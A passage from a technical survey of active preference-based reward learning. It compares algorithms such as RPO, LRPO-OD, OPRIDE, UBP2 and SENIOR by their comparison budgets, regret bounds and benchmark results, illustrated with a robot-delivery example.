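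The largest achievable lead is a convex function of the weights, so its maximum over the ellipsoid is at a point on the surface, and it is at least as large everywhere beyond the tangent plane at that point. A normal draw lands beyond this plane about 16 percent of the time, and the proof uses a simpler lower bound of 8.6 percent. RPO therefore finds an informative pair in a fixed share of its rounds. However, a typical draw is about √d times as long as the ellipsoid's radius, so a large lead may come from the length of the draw instead of the uncertainty of the pair. The proof therefore guarantees a pair with only about 1/√d of the largest uncertainty, which adds a factor of d to the number of comparisons.

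Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that RPO's regret over T rounds is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms. A second version, which aims only for a good final policy, needs on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons. They contrast this with REGIME's combined bound of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε², whose first term counts exploration. RPO's bound leaves out the episodes that the ordinary algorithm uses in step 3, so the two methods can be compared only on how many human comparisons they need. By these bounds, RPO needs d/κ times as many as REGIME. With d = 20, this is about four times as many when κ is 5.1 and about 1/1,100 as many when κ is 22,000.

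The smaller power of κ comes from a better analysis of the estimate. The log-likelihood of the answers is higher under the fitted weights than under the true weights, but only by order d. Since the curvature of the log-likelihood is at least 1/κ of its value for direct reports, the squared error is at most of order κd, compared with κ²d in REGIME's analysis. REGIME also fits its weights by maximum likelihood, so the same argument would probably improve its bound.

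Step 3 can require a lot of planning. With d = 20, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 4 million rounds, and each round poses a new planning problem. If the ordinary algorithm explored from scratch every time, the episodes would far outnumber the comparisons. Reward-free exploration would avoid this, because one set of recorded episodes can be used for every reward that RPO draws later. But Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that in practice engineers mostly use policy optimization, which needs new episodes for each reward.

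### When the answers can wait until the end

The version of RPO that aims for a good final policy draws its weights around zero instead of around the current estimate. The spread of the draw depends on the round number and the design matrix, which depends only on the recorded trajectories. Human answers therefore don't affect which policies this version runs.

As printed, the algorithm requests a comparison and refits the weights in every round. But exploration never uses the results, so an engineer could run all the rounds first and send every pair to annotators in one batch. The final policy is the best one for the average of the estimates from all rounds, and a program can compute those estimates afterwards by adding the answers in their original order, so the guarantee is unchanged. Like REGIME, this version of RPO is therefore decoupled in time, and its number of comparisons does not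 depend on the transitions.

It also shares REGIME's lack of focus. In the cup example, suppose the first draw samples the two weights independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The robot then stays in the kitchen with probability 37.5 percent, takes the lounge with probability 39 percent and takes the corridor with probability 23 percent. Even after a thousand answers in favour of delivery, later draws are still centred on zero, so the robot keeps staying in the kitchen in many rounds and regret can grow in proportion to T.

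### Closing a batch when the design matrix has grown

When RPO draws its weights around the estimate, it needs answers during training, but not after every round. The second algorithm, Lazy Randomized Preference Optimization with Optimal Design (LRPO-OD), collects them in batches.

1. It keeps drawing rewards around the last estimate, finds a policy for each and runs it alongside a fixed comparison policy, the best one for that estimate. It records the pairs of trajectories without asking anyone.
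2. Alongside Σ, which covers the comparisons that people have answered, it keeps a second matrix W. This is what Σ would become if people compared every pair in the batch.
3. When the determinant of W exceeds 1 + C times that of Σ, for a chosen constant C, the batch closes.
4. The algorithm picks the recorded pair that would increase the determinant of Σ most, adds it to Σ and repeats. It stops when the determinant of Σ has reached that of W, or when it has picked as many pairs as the batch contains.
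5. People compare the selected pairs, in any order and in parallel. The algorithm refits the weights, computes a new comparison policy and starts an empty batch.

The determinant measures how much the comparisons have narrowed down the weights as a whole. The volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so doubling the determinant shrinks the volume by about 29 percent if the ellipsoid's radius stays the same. Statisticians call a set of measurements that maximizes this determinant a D-optimal design.

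To illustrate step 4, suppose Σ started as 1.5 times the identity matrix and people have compared a successful corridor trip with a stuck one nine times. Those comparisons tested only the value of an arrival, so Σ has 10.5 and 1.5 on its diagonal and a determinant of 15.75. With C = 1, the batch closes when the determinant of W exceeds 31.5. The comparison policy takes the corridor, and the new policies mostly do the same. The robot records four pairs of successful corridor trips, two pairs of a successful and a stuck corridor trip, one pair of a successful corridor trip and a lounge trip, and finally one pair of a stuck trip and a lounge trip. This last pair raises the determinant of W from 31.25 to 46.25 and closes the batch.

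The table shows the fraction by which each kind of pair would increase the determinant of Σ.

| Question | Both successful | Successful or stuck | Successful or lounge | Stuck or lounge | Choice | Determinant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.76 | stuck or lounge | 27.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.43 | stuck or lounge | 39.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.30 | successful or lounge | 52.25 |

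Asking three questions increases the determinant more than comparing all eight pairs would. The robot recorded the stuck trip and the lounge trip together only once, but the selection includes that pair twice, so two people should compare those trips. The algorithm never selects a comparison between two successful corridor trips, because they have identical features.

### How many batches and how many questions

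The regret of LRPO-OD is of order √((1 + C)κd³T), so waiting for a batch increases the bound for RPO only by a constant factor. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues state that the number of batches is at most

(d/log(1 + C))·log(1 + TM²/(λd)),

where M limits the length of a feature difference and λ is the starting value of the design matrix. With d = 20, C = 1, M = λ = 1 and a million rounds, this is about 310 batches. Raising C to 3 would halve that number and increase the regret bound by about 40 percent.

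The bound on the number of batches needs a small correction because the selection in step 4 may run out of picks before the determinant of Σ reaches that of W. Picking the best pair each time still guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. Dividing the bound by 0.63 gives about 490 batches. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives fewer than 310, but it applies this factor in the wrong direction. The algorithm therefore stops to collect answers a few hundred times in a million rounds.

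Batches get larger over time. If the comparisons test all 20 directions about equally, the determinant doubles whenever the number of comparisons grows by 3.5 percent, so a batch contains about 350 pairs after 10,000 rounds and about 35,000 after a million.

The theorem bounds the number of questions only by the number of recorded pairs. If all recorded pairs are equally informative, the selection saves no questions, and the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues shows that regret of order √T requires on the order of T comparisons in the worst case. PR-LSVI limits the number of questions in advance, but its regret is higher as a result. LRPO-OD reduces the number of questions only when a batch contains many redundant pairs, as in the example.

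Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that must move left and right to keep a pole upright. A program generated the preferences from the simulator's reward. For step 3 they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, with 30 updates per round. Each of the 30 rounds produced five pairs of 150-step trajectories, so RPO collected at most 150 comparisons. They compared RPO with two batched versions, LRPO-OD and one that submits every recorded pair, and ran each method ten times with C = 1.

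All three methods reached about the same reward as PPO trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD did best and used the fewest comparisons. It also used the fewest when the draws were centred on zero. In that setting, the final policies were good but performance during training was poor, as the theory predicts.

The paper contrasts the 150 comparisons with the 4,915,200 reward values that PPO received from the simulator. The method needed far less feedback but more simulated experience. If each PPO update used as many simulator steps as in the PPO baseline, the 30 rounds took about 88 million steps, 18 times the baseline's total. That is a good tradeoff in a fast simulator, where a whole experiment took under three minutes, but not on a physical robot. The task is also simple, and the experiments did not test people's answers or compare the method with REGIME or PR-LSVI.

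### Choosing from an existing dataset

Laboratories often have large collections of recorded behaviour, so a program only has to choose which recordings people should compare. Kong and Yang's method selects comparisons with the widest disagreement about the reward. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a program should instead select comparisons where the disagreement affects the best policy.

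Suppose one recording shows the robot standing in a storage room for 50 steps. One plausible reward subtracts 1 point for each step there, and another subtracts 5. The two totals for this recording differ by 200 points, so a rule that chooses comparisons by differences in reward would select it. But under both rewards the robot should leave the room at once, so a person's answer would not change what the robot does.

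OPRIDE therefore measures disagreement about values, where the value of a state is the total reward the robot can still earn from there by acting well. If the robot can leave the storage room immediately, the room has nearly the same value under the two rewards.

1. It trains several reward networks on random resamples of the answers so far.
2. For each reward network, it trains a value function on the recordings.
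3. It looks for two recordings τ₁ and τ₂ and two value functions V₁ and V₂ that maximize |(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|. The two value functions then disagree as much as possible about how the recordings compare.
4. A person compares the two recordings, and the process starts again.

After the last comparison, OPRIDE labels all recordings with the average of the learned rewards and trains a policy on them. Where the value functions disagree strongly, it gives less weight to future rewards, so that errors in the learned reward do less damage. OPRIDE needs no new episodes, but the annotator has to wait after every answer while the program retrains its networks.

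Yang and colleagues allowed ten comparisons per task, each between two 50-step segments. On ten simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks from the Meta-World collection, OPRIDE averaged 65.3, compared with 57.0 for the best of four other methods. On six maze tasks the difference was smaller, 56.8 to 52.8.

An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks gives more direct evidence for the argument, because the methods differed only in how they chose the questions. With so few questions, choosing them by disagreement about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. The published scores average 57 and 58 respectively, compared with 83 for OPRIDE.

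A policy trained on good recordings can succeed even with a wrong reward, so the ten answers do not account for all of OPRIDE's score. On the task of pushing an object, training with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1. The other four preference-based methods scored at most 30.7, three of them below 17, so their learned rewards were worse than a zero reward on this task. On a sweeping task, the zero reward scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5. Over the seven tasks in this test, the zero reward averaged about 37 and OPRIDE about 60.

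Yang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealized version, which replaces the networks with confidence sets and runs new policies to obtain the trajectories for its questions. Its loss is at most of order

√(C·ln(N|Q||Π|)/(N(1 − γ)²)) + √(κ·dim·ln(K|ΔR|)/(K(1 − γ))),

where N is the size of the dataset and K the number of comparisons. Here C measures how well the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour, γ is the factor by which each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward, and |Q|, |Π| and |ΔR| are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and reward differences. If the questions use only recorded trajectories, a third term appears, which also shrinks as N grows. More recordings reduce only the terms with N, so they cannot replace comparisons.

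In this theorem, dim is the eluder dimension of the reward-difference class, so the theorem does not support the argument for value disagreement. The authors expect the class of optimal value functions to have a much smaller dimension, but their bound does not use that dimension. The bound also does not explain why ten comparisons are enough. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, total rewards can differ by 100, which makes κ about 10⁴³.

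### Measuring what an answer would reveal

Other researchers still choose questions by how much the answers would reveal about the reward, but they measure this more carefully. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compute how much the answer to each question would reduce uncertainty about the reward network. They take the uncertainty of the predicted answer and subtract the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the reward were known.

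If half the plausible networks give the first trajectory a 10 percent chance of winning and the other half give it 90 percent, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. If every network predicts 50 percent, the answer is just as unpredictable but provides no information. The measure is also close to zero for the earlier example with plausible gaps of 9 and 10.

Keeping track of which networks are plausible is difficult. For a network with 100,000 weights, a table of how the errors in every pair of weights are related has 10 billion entries. Zhou and Biyik let the weights vary in only a few directions, which they find from a short initial training run. With 100 directions, the table has 10,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements, updates the table without retraining the network.

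In tests on recorded control tasks, their method learned preferences with as few or fewer questions compared with four other ways of representing uncertainty in neural networks, and it ran much faster. Policies trained on its learned rewards were competitive with those from the other methods, so a better reward model did not clearly produce better policies. This fits the argument behind OPRIDE.

### Query budgets when the robot is still learning

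Methods that start without recordings use many more comparisons. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains several models each of the reward, the transitions and the values. At every step, it simulates possible trajectories and chooses the one with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty. The tests covered ten Meta-World tasks over a million environment steps, with 500 comparisons for closing a door and up to 10,000 for using a hammer. The success rate averaged 76 percent over all of training, compared with 63 percent when the same program did not use uncertainty.

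The program ranks pairs of segments by the average predicted probability that the first segment wins, plus the standard deviation of that prediction across the models. This rule can favour less informative comparisons. A pair scores 0.99 if all models predict 99 percent, but only 0.8 if half predict 20 percent and half predict 80 percent, even though the answer would reveal far more in the second case. The rule still helped, as the success rate was lower without it, at 69 percent. This may be because it favours segments with high predicted rewards, where accurate rewards matter most to the policy.

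*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions that are easy to answer, preferring pairs of segments in which the robot arm clearly moves, and moves in different directions. It also rewards the robot for visiting places that are common in preferred segments but that it has rarely been to. On six Meta-World tasks, with 250 or 1,000 comparisons over a million steps, the better of two versions succeeded in 97 percent of final tests, compared with 70 percent for the best existing method. In a separate test on a lock, it came close to 100 percent with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed at least 1,000 to do the same. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation succeeded in an average of 84 percent of attempts over four tasks with 20 attempts each, compared with 58 percent for the best alternative.

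In the simulations, a program answered every question according to the true reward, so no pair was harder to judge than any other. The experiments therefore could not measure how much easy questions help people, and the improvement must have other causes, such as the more varied movements in the selected segments.

The lack of errors in the answers also helps explain why these budgets are so much smaller than the theoretical counts. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, people misjudge more than a quarter of the pairs whose rewards differ by at most 1. When Ni and colleagues made only 10 percent of the answers wrong, performance fell sharply on both tasks they tried.

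| Method | Comparisons per task | New environment steps | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRPO-OD | at most 150 | about 88 million | regret and number of batches, for linear rewards |
| OPRIDE | 10 | none | loss, for an idealized version |
| UBP2 | 500 to 10,000 | 1 million | regret per episode, if the reward model is reliable |
| SENIOR | 250 or 1,000 | 1 million | none |

UBP2's regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, provided the uncertainty of the learned reward is correct. The guarantee does not establish how many comparisons are enough to make that uncertainty correct, and Nabail and colleagues list the lack of a connection to preference learning as a limitation.

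The budgets also do not show which methods are better, because the methods were tested on different tasks and scored differently. The 76 percent for UBP2 is an average over training, while the 97 percent for SENIOR is for the final policies.

### Text generation

A language model writes a response by adding one token at a time to the text, so the transitions are known. An episode requires only computing time, and the remaining problem is choosing which responses people should compare. Searching for a pair is also much easier than for a robot. Sixteen candidate responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, and a program can compute each pair's uncertainty directly. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that most existing methods for selecting comparisons by optimal design depend on such a finite list of options.

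The list of candidate responses still matters, because a selection rule cannot choose a good response that the model never generates. The algorithm for language models by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore also improves the candidates, by drawing one response in each pair from a policy that explores.
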